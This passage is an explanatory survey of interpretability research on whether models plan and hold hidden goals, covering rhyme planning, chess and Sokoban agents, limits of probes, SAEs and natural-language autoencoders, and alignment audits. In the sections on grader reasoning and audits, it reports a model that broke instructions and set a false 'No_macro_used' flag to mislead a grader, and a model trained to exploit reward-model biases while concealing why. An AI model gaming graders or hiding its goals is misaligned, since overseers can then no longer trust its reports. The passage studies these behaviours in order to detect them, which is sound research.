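A stricter version of the test failed on Opus 4.6. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, instead of adding the difference, the rhyme stayed the same. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they could use an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had found the plan. The test may have failed on Opus 4.6 because its NLA was trained at a layer where the plan has less influence, or because the plan is spread over several tokens.

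The attribution graph explained more than the NLA, connecting the sound of the first line to two candidates and one of those candidates to the choice of "like". The NLA did not show where the rabbit came from or which later words depended on it, and it made up details, such as an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt. But it produced a readable hypothesis without anyone labelling features and tracing their connections, and the researchers could test that hypothesis by editing a few English words. An auditor who didn't already suspect a plan would find one more easily with the NLA, and could then use the graph, which is better for finding out what the plan did.

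### Models that represent a rhyme but don't use it

Both studies concern Anthropic's own models. Experiments on open models show how misleading it can be to look only at what a model represents.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's rhyme word about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break did clearly better than a probe on the first word of the new line. This looks like a plan that forms at the line break, as in Claude.

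They then checked whether the models used this information. They took a first line ending in "fright", replaced activations with those from a version ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". They patched every layer at one position, and the table gives the share of completions across five such pairs that took the new rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
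|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The other models drew on the rhyme word itself while writing the second line. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up information from the word before it, whether or not the model uses it later. An auditor with only the probes would have concluded that all three of the largest models had the same plan.

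Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme reached the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, so they ranked heads by how much they attended from the line break to the rhyme word and tested the top ones together. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activation changed, recorded each head's output at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. Patching five heads switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire residual stream at the best single layer. Patching random heads or the MLPs at the line break had no effect. These percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between models is too large to be sampling error.

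Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a similar conclusion by steering 23 open models. They took the average difference between activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token. Steering at the rhyme word worked in nearly every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the effect to later words. Inserting only those heads' steered outputs recovered 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples. The two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected the choice of word only at certain points, usually near the end, so their attention patterns alone would not have shown when the plan mattered.

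The two groups disagree about how much small models plan backwards. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so its lines must have been leading up to the rhyme to some extent. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning occurs in all models with at least 1 billion parameters.

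Hanna and Ameisen ran a harder test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered a model towards a new rhyme, let it write the line, and checked whether the new wording made that rhyme any easier to reach than the old wording had. It didn't, although the steering changed the rhyme itself about 40% of the time in the larger models. Their feature circuits suggest this is because the models look for the rhyme late, which is closer to improvising than to planning ahead as Claude did. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it needs.

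Both results could be right if these models prepare only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of this in Qwen-3 14B, such as a feature for saying "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also found planning over a single word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can say "accountant". Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the plan seems to work partly through an intermediate step that selects the article.

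Where researchers look also affects what they count as a plan. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported that Claude's planning site had a counterpart in two small open models. According to a July 2026 correction, the counterpart was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model's answer, and intervening at the line break had no effect. Committing to a word just before producing it is much weaker evidence of planning than committing to it at the line break.

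### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can check whether a plan in a game is good, which is difficult with verse. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could ask what information was on a given square and which attention heads carried it to another.

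The researchers wanted positions that a player can't solve by rules of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles, they discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' moves, and Leela has to calculate that far ahead to determine that giving up the knight is right.

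For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that affected Leela greatly but the weaker network hardly at all. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

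Information about the third move must reach the decision about the first. One head in layer 12 carries it back by often attending from the first move's landing square to the third move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight's jumps or a rook's ranks and files. The researchers took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from reading that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece could do after landing.

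The researchers then built a probe with the same form as the attention score of the head in layer 12. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, it estimates the landing square $t_3$ of the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^T U^T V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation on square $y$, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The researchers used a routing result to decide how to look for the content, which reverses the usual order.

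*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work of Jenner and colleagues and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that Leela solves, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

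### When the plan loses

A network can have a correct, influential plan and still do something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess network Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quieter moves.

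Leela still looked ahead in these puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square and cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 both had effects similar to those in puzzles that Leela solves, though somewhat smaller. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

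The steering result is not conclusive, because puzzles reward aggressive moves. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering setting also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain probably came from making Leela play more aggressively rather than from removing an obstacle to its plan. Leela solved 519 new puzzles with this setting but failed 129 that it had been getting right.

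In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have reversed the choice. A researcher who followed only the attention heads would have found a working plan and confirmed that it affected the output, but would still have predicted the wrong move, as would a researcher who only read the plan with a probe. Predicting the move also requires finding whatever competes with the plan, and in this network much of that was in the final MLP, which moves no information between squares.

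### Sokoban and maze agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Several groups have studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and influences them. The network also walks in circles at the start of some levels, a habit that training rewarded and that gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

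Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes for concepts that a planner would need, traced how plans developed inside the network, and confirmed that altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour. The planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra time to compute.

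These studies started with content. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) adds an account of the mechanism. Many of the network's channels directly represent its tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later. To see how the network builds a plan, the researchers then analysed the convolutional kernels, which pass information between neighbouring squares much as attention heads do in Leela. They could interpret what the kernels did to the channels because they had already identified what the channels represented.

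Work on Sokoban also provides some evidence of a goal that carries over to new situations. Taufeeque and colleagues used their findings to run the network on puzzles much larger than those it had trained on, and the plan representations still worked.

In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that had been trained to reach a piece of cheese. Eleven of its channels tracked the cheese's location, and editing them partly redirected the agent. But in training the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and in new mazes the agent sometimes went to that corner instead of to the cheese. Finding channels that represented a goal and influenced the agent's behaviour was therefore not enough to know which goal it would pursue in a given maze.

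### Unspoken reasoning about graders

A language model's goal can't be looked up in the rules of a game. The most worrying possible goals come from training, where a model may learn to aim for a high score instead of doing what the user asked.

Anthropic's researchers found signs of unstated reasoning while auditing Claude Mythos Preview before its release. In one training transcript, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

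Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test this reading on Mythos Preview. Their causal evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and the toy prompt described earlier, which rewards even numbers although the user asks for an odd one. Opus never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned both the reward and the possibility that the exchange was an alignment test. Changing "reward" to "penalty" at a single token made odd answers more common than a random change did.

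The toy result is good evidence that an NLA can pick up a belief about rewards that affects a model's answer, but it is weak evidence about the macro case. The toy result was fragile, and the two cases involve different models. The toy prompt also states the reward outright, whereas in the macro case the model would have had to infer that a grader existed. Anyone could read the misleading variable in the macro case. An NLA's verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might produce a plausible story about a grader from an activation that encodes little more than a false statement in a script. A more direct test of the reading would have been to edit the grader out of the description in Mythos Preview and check whether the model still wrote the variable.

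On another transcript, the researchers did combine an NLA with tracing. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and was attending back to it. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think that the model noticed the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who only searched the text for "deception" could have reached a much more alarming conclusion.

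### From short plans to long tasks

In most of these cases, content methods found the candidate goal, and an intervention then showed whether it affected the model's behaviour. The intervention didn't always require tracing. Ma and Rui could tell that Qwen3-32B didn't use the line break just by patching the line break. Tracing explained how a plan reached the decision, as in Gemma and Leela, and helped distinguish a cached answer from an attempt to deceive. So it is roughly right that content methods find goals and routing methods show whether those goals drive action, as long as the tracing includes MLPs and any competing influences on the decision.

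Neither kind of method has made much progress on long agentic tasks. The plans researchers have traced in language models cover at most a line of verse, whereas an AI agent may write many thousands of tokens while working towards a goal it never names. Attribution graphs usually start from one output token, such as "rabbit", and a hidden goal may not produce any single token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as the decision to make a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to use a probe or a difference in activations to find a direction that represents the action, and then trace what contributed to it. Hanna and Ameisen note that few researchers have tried this. It would also require transcoders, which are scarce for large open models.

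Content methods can at least be applied to parts of a long transcript. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" during safety tests in which the model's output didn't make its strategy explicit. But someone has to choose which parts to read, because reading every token with an NLA takes too much compute, and sampling can miss a great deal. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to read 50 random tokens from each response, out of several thousand. The NLA detected awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than a grader that just read the model's output.

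There is even less evidence that a language model pursues one internal goal from one situation to the next. A wish to satisfy graders could influence many tasks, but the evidence for it so far comes from individual transcripts and a toy prompt. To show that it is a lasting goal, researchers would have to find the same representation in unrelated tasks and show that changing it alters the model's choices in each. This is easier in models trained to have a hidden goal, because researchers know in advance what to look for.

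## How much of a model each kind of method leaves unexplained

What a method leaves unexplained matters far more for ruling out problems in a model than for explaining misbehaviour that somebody has already seen. For example, an auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal by finding it once, but to show that it has none, the auditor has to look everywhere a goal could be and be able to recognise one there. Content and routing methods both leave a lot unexplained, and routing methods that start from features also miss whatever those features fail to capture.

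### What SAEs miss

One way to measure an SAE's gaps is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and check how much worse the model gets at predicting text. OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The abilities that a model gains only from the other nine-tenths probably include many that an auditor would worry about.

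An SAE can also lack a feature for a concept that the model has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in the SAE's training data, or that a model has pieced together from many documents. Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different features. An auditor who finds no feature for sabotage therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE missed it.

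The gaps also appear in practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did very well. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse, especially on the new kinds of message, and adapting the SAEs to chat data removed only about half the difference. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

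Researchers at Stanford got a similar result with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests how well methods detect a given concept in text and steer a model towards it. Subtracting one average activation from another beat SAEs at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that edits activations.

Defenders of SAEs reply that the tests used them badly, and later work did find that SAEs can compete at steering when researchers choose features by their effect on the output. They also point out that both tests start from a concept already named, while SAEs are meant to find concepts nobody has named. The second point is a fair reply to the claim that SAEs are useless, and the DeepMind team itself found them helpful for spotting flaws in datasets. But it doesn't support the claim that a model contains nothing bad, because finding some unexpected concepts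 is much easier than finding all of them.

A long list of sensible-looking features isn't good evidence of coverage either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. This applies equally to routing and content methods.

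### True themes and false details

NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in activations, leaving 20–40% unexplained. Variance is a poor measure of importance, so it is hard to know how much this matters. In the J-lens experiments, the part of a probe that produced most of its causal effect made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance. Even when an NLA misses only 20% of the variance, the missing part could easily include the representation of a goal.

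A higher score doesn't guarantee better descriptions, either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the ones for two smaller Claude models throughout training, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that researchers expected to be there. (The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. In one case, the NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

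They suggest some rules for reading the descriptions. Claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims are at least related to the subject. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. The reconstructor offers a third check. If $z$ is the description and $z_{-c}$ is the same description without claim $c$, one can compute

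$$\|h - AR(z_{-c})\|^2 - \|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

which is how much worse the reconstruction gets when the claim is missing. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single texts were too noisy to settle whether a given claim was true.

All of this evidence concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care more about claims like "the model suspects a test", and nobody has shown that the same rules work for those. If training has biased a verbalizer toward saying that models are thinking about graders, it may make the same false claim at ten tokens in a row, so repetition could mislead auditors.

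Omissions weaken a claim that nothing is wrong more than invented details do, because an invented detail wastes an auditor's time but an omission goes unnoticed. The verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens, and its training rewards whatever helps most with reconstruction. Mentioning a goal that changes an activation only slightly would add almost nothing to the reward, so the verbalizer may leave it out. What an NLA leaves out also depends on the layer it reads. In a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, an NLA near the middle layer described the behaviour as exploiting known biases, while an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

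### Too many paths

Routing methods have a counting problem. Suppose a model has 32 attention heads in each layer. At every layer, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 33 options. Between two features that are $L$ layers apart, the number of possible paths is

$$33^L$$

That is 33 for one layer, about 39 million for five and about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ for ten, not counting the MLPs or the token positions visited along the way.

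This is why Kamath and colleagues put an SAE at every layer. They also tried SAEs on the attention layers' outputs and transcoders that replace those layers, but in both designs errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. An error node shows that something influenced the output but not what, so tracing stops there.

Errors also multiply inside an attention score. Write the streams at the query and key positions as $f_q + e_q$ and $f_k + e_k$, where $f$ is the part that features explain and $e$ is the error. With $M = W_Q^T W_K$, the score is

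$$f_q^T M f_k + f_q^T M e_k + e_q^T M f_k + e_q^T M e_k$$

Only the first term is a sum over pairs of labelled features. In a simple case where features account for 80% of what the head reads on each side, they explain 64% of the score. Real errors may be less evenly spread, but an SAE that reconstructs activations well can still leave much of the routing unexplained.

When one head is disabled, other heads can also do its work. Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3–10% of Claude's heads at once to stop it copying a name. An auditor who disables a head and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the head plays no part in the behaviour. There are soon too many combinations to test. A model with 1,024 heads has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million sets of three, and 3% of its heads is about 30. Head loadings narrow the search, but only for a behaviour that the auditor has already produced.

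Competition between positions causes a further gap. Softmax lets a head follow a rule like "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. For example, a head might give the developer's instructions a score of 6 and the user's a score of 3. When both are in the prompt, the developer's get about 95% of the attention. Without the developer's instructions, the user's get all of it, although their score and the features behind it haven't changed. An auditor who studied only the link to the user's instructions would miss the rule. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time, so they say they would have missed any such logic and don't know how often heads use it.

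### One head, several jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger et al., May 2026) provides the best evidence on how well routing methods describe ordinary attention heads. It presents a tool for seeing what a head does across a wide range of text, rather than on the prompts that made researchers interested in it. The results for two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku make it seem less likely that researchers can list everything a model's heads do.

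Researchers had previously studied one of these heads because it helps Claude track how long the current line of text is. *HeadVis* showed that the head had three unrelated jobs. The known job was attending from one line break to an earlier one. The head also links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three jobs formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and together they covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

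Even in this easy case, the attributions did not show that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, the limit described earlier. The researchers could find this limit by trying every year because there were only a thousand inputs. If a head responded differently to one unusual instruction among billions, nobody could find the exception that way.

The other head is the one that picked out the foreign city in 98% of 185 test sentences. The researchers also found the reason in its weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.) The head's query and key matrices reverse this, giving an average of −0.47 for a country's own cities and about 0 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore favors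 the foreign city over the country's own cities.

Yet this did not explain what the head does in ordinary text. Some of the passages that activated it most weren't about places at all. In others, it attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour the mechanism explains. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

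They had trouble even stating a hypothesis precise enough to test for a third head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions. Different features trigger it in different situations, and saying that it copies "relevant" content is too vague to predict where it will attend.

Methods for explaining MLPs are further along, because transcoders can break a layer into features that are often easy to describe. Nobody has a comparably good way to break up an attention layer. Unlike an MLP neuron, which always writes in a single direction, an attention head can write in many. One head can therefore do several unrelated jobs, and later layers can still separate the results. Some jobs may also be spread over several heads, though Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are optimistic that clear examples of these behaviors will help researchers develop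 better methods.

### Are neurons already legible?

All of this assumes that researchers must untangle a model before they can read it. Anthropic (2022) expressed the common view that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features, and researchers developed SAEs largely because of this view. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the view is based on a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for tangled neurons while at OpenAI.

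InceptionV1, an old image-recognition model, has a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share. In another well-known example, the model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

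Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had looked interpretable. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same, retrained it with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed for other reasons, and judged 99–100% of that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata therefore attributes the earlier difficulty to flaws in the architecture, not to the network running out of neurons and packing unrelated concepts together.

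Cammarata claims that neurons in language models that seem to have several jobs have usually grown from one job into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

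Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles unexplained in Qwen3-32B. The model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons with two poles each, and the unexplained share is 2–4% of the resulting 3.3 million or so poles. A dangerous behaviour could use neurons that are hard to read.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then took measurements on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations, loss rose by only 2.9%.

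The 2.9% rise in loss is like training with a little over half the compute, if loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute, as it did in an early scaling study. This is still much better than the figure for GPT-4's SAE, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison. More importantly, the remaining 7.8% of activations kept their exact values, so the test shows that a model can do without weak activations but doesn't show that anyone understands the strong ones.

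Other tests came closer to measuring understanding. An AI agent wrote a short description of each neuron tested, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't make the neuron fire were random text. But if the 5% error rate applied equally to both kinds of passage, the model would wrongly predict firing about 50 times for each correct prediction of firing, for a neuron that fires on one passage in a thousand. The researchers also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

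Shone and Dunlap (2026) add support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons write into the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, and adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the apostle. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. At detecting harmful text, neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

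The strongest objection so far is that larger models need more neurons per token, although those neurons are a smaller share of the total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found this by testing 23 open models and measuring how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
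| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So even if every neuron had a clear description, someone would still have to work out what 286,000 of them do together on one token. The Goodfire figure also excludes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better method of choosing neurons lowers this to 12%.

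*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes a mixed reaction from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata concedes that some people have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

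Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A person could know what 90% of a large company's employees do and still have very little idea why the company made a particular decision. Hilton's standard is the relevant one for claiming that a model contains nothing bad. The neuron results also concern MLPs, so they don't make attention any easier to explain.

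### Cost and architecture

Even a method that could explain most of a model will leave much of it unexplained in practice if nobody can afford to run it everywhere. Probes take almost no compute, but each covers only one property. SAEs take a lot of compute to train. Google DeepMind used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute to train Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. If each chip performs $10^{14}$ operations per second and costs $1.20–2.00 per hour, that would cost roughly $210,000–350,000, for models far smaller than today's best. Once the SAEs are trained, applying them to each token takes little compute.

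NLAs take a lot of compute to train and to use. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and writes up to 500 tokens about each activation, so describing every token at a single layer would take up to about 500 times as much compute as running the model. QK attribution needs an SAE for every layer and a person to interpret the results for each prompt. If a person needed three hours per head, describing 1,024 heads would take about a year and a half of full-time work, and *HeadVis* suggests that some of the descriptions would be wrong. AI agents could describe heads much faster, as they already do for neurons.

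| Method | Cost before use | Cost of each explanation | What a new model design could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples | Negligible | Little, but it needs refitting |
| SAE | High | Low once features have labels | Little, but it needs retraining |
| NLA | Very high | Up to 500 generated tokens | Little, but it needs retraining |
| QK attribution | An SAE for every layer | Analysis of each prompt | The formula for attention scores |
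| Neuron descriptions | None | Experiments on each neuron | The neurons' legibility |

Content methods that read the residual stream depend less on a model's design, since they need only activations. QK attribution depends on exactly how heads compute their scores. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. The weight that a head gives to a pair of features then becomes

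$$\phi_i^T W_Q^T R_{d}\, W_K \phi_j$$

where $R_d$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $d$ between the two tokens. The same two features may attract each other when they are five tokens apart and barely interact at five thousand. Kamath and colleagues say that their approach can handle all the common designs they know of, but an explanation from a short prompt may not carry over to a long one.

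Results about neurons could be more fragile. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the experts' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the router depends less on which token it receives. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures. Cammarata's own experiment gives a reason to check. If changes that engineers made for other purposes turned InceptionV1's last layer from almost unreadable to almost fully readable, another change could unintentionally make a future model harder to read.

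## Audits for hidden goals and misbehaviour

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has tendencies its developers don't want, such as sycophancy or a hidden goal. Anthropic conducted one before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that nobody can be sure what an audit missed.

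An audit has roughly three stages. The auditor forms a hypothesis about what is wrong, confirms it, and looks for the cause so that somebody can fix the problem. The cause can mean the mechanism that produced the behaviour on one prompt, or the training data that gave the model that mechanism. Routing methods can directly reveal only the mechanism.

At every stage, an auditor has simpler alternatives to interpretability, such as questioning the model, reading its written reasoning, editing a prompt and running it again, or searching the training data. Content and routing methods are useful in an audit only if they add something to these alternatives.

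### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a known flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever it expects a reward model to like. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.)

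The researchers first trained the target on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to find the goal behind the whole set of behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as the added chocolate.

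*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, where auditors could find the documents about the invented study. The human result is therefore weak evidence that reading a model's internals helps auditors.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts, since four independent runs at 13% would include at least one win about 43% of the time.

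Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning, but their contributions are hard to separate. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on data without the documents about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

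Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) removed this shortcut by training both an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. Without access to the target's training data, agents with the NLA found the motive 12–15% of the time. Agents without the NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models.

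The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. The NLA helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those limited to the first-stage data. The latter typically searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once.

This is the best evidence so far that a content method can supply the hypothesis in an audit, but several choices favoured the NLA. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had located the motive, whereas the auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to read. They also extended the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. To win, an agent had to show that the target knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, which is a question about content. The agent's main tools were conversation, the NLA, the SAE and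 the data search, so the game didn't test routing methods.

### AuditBench

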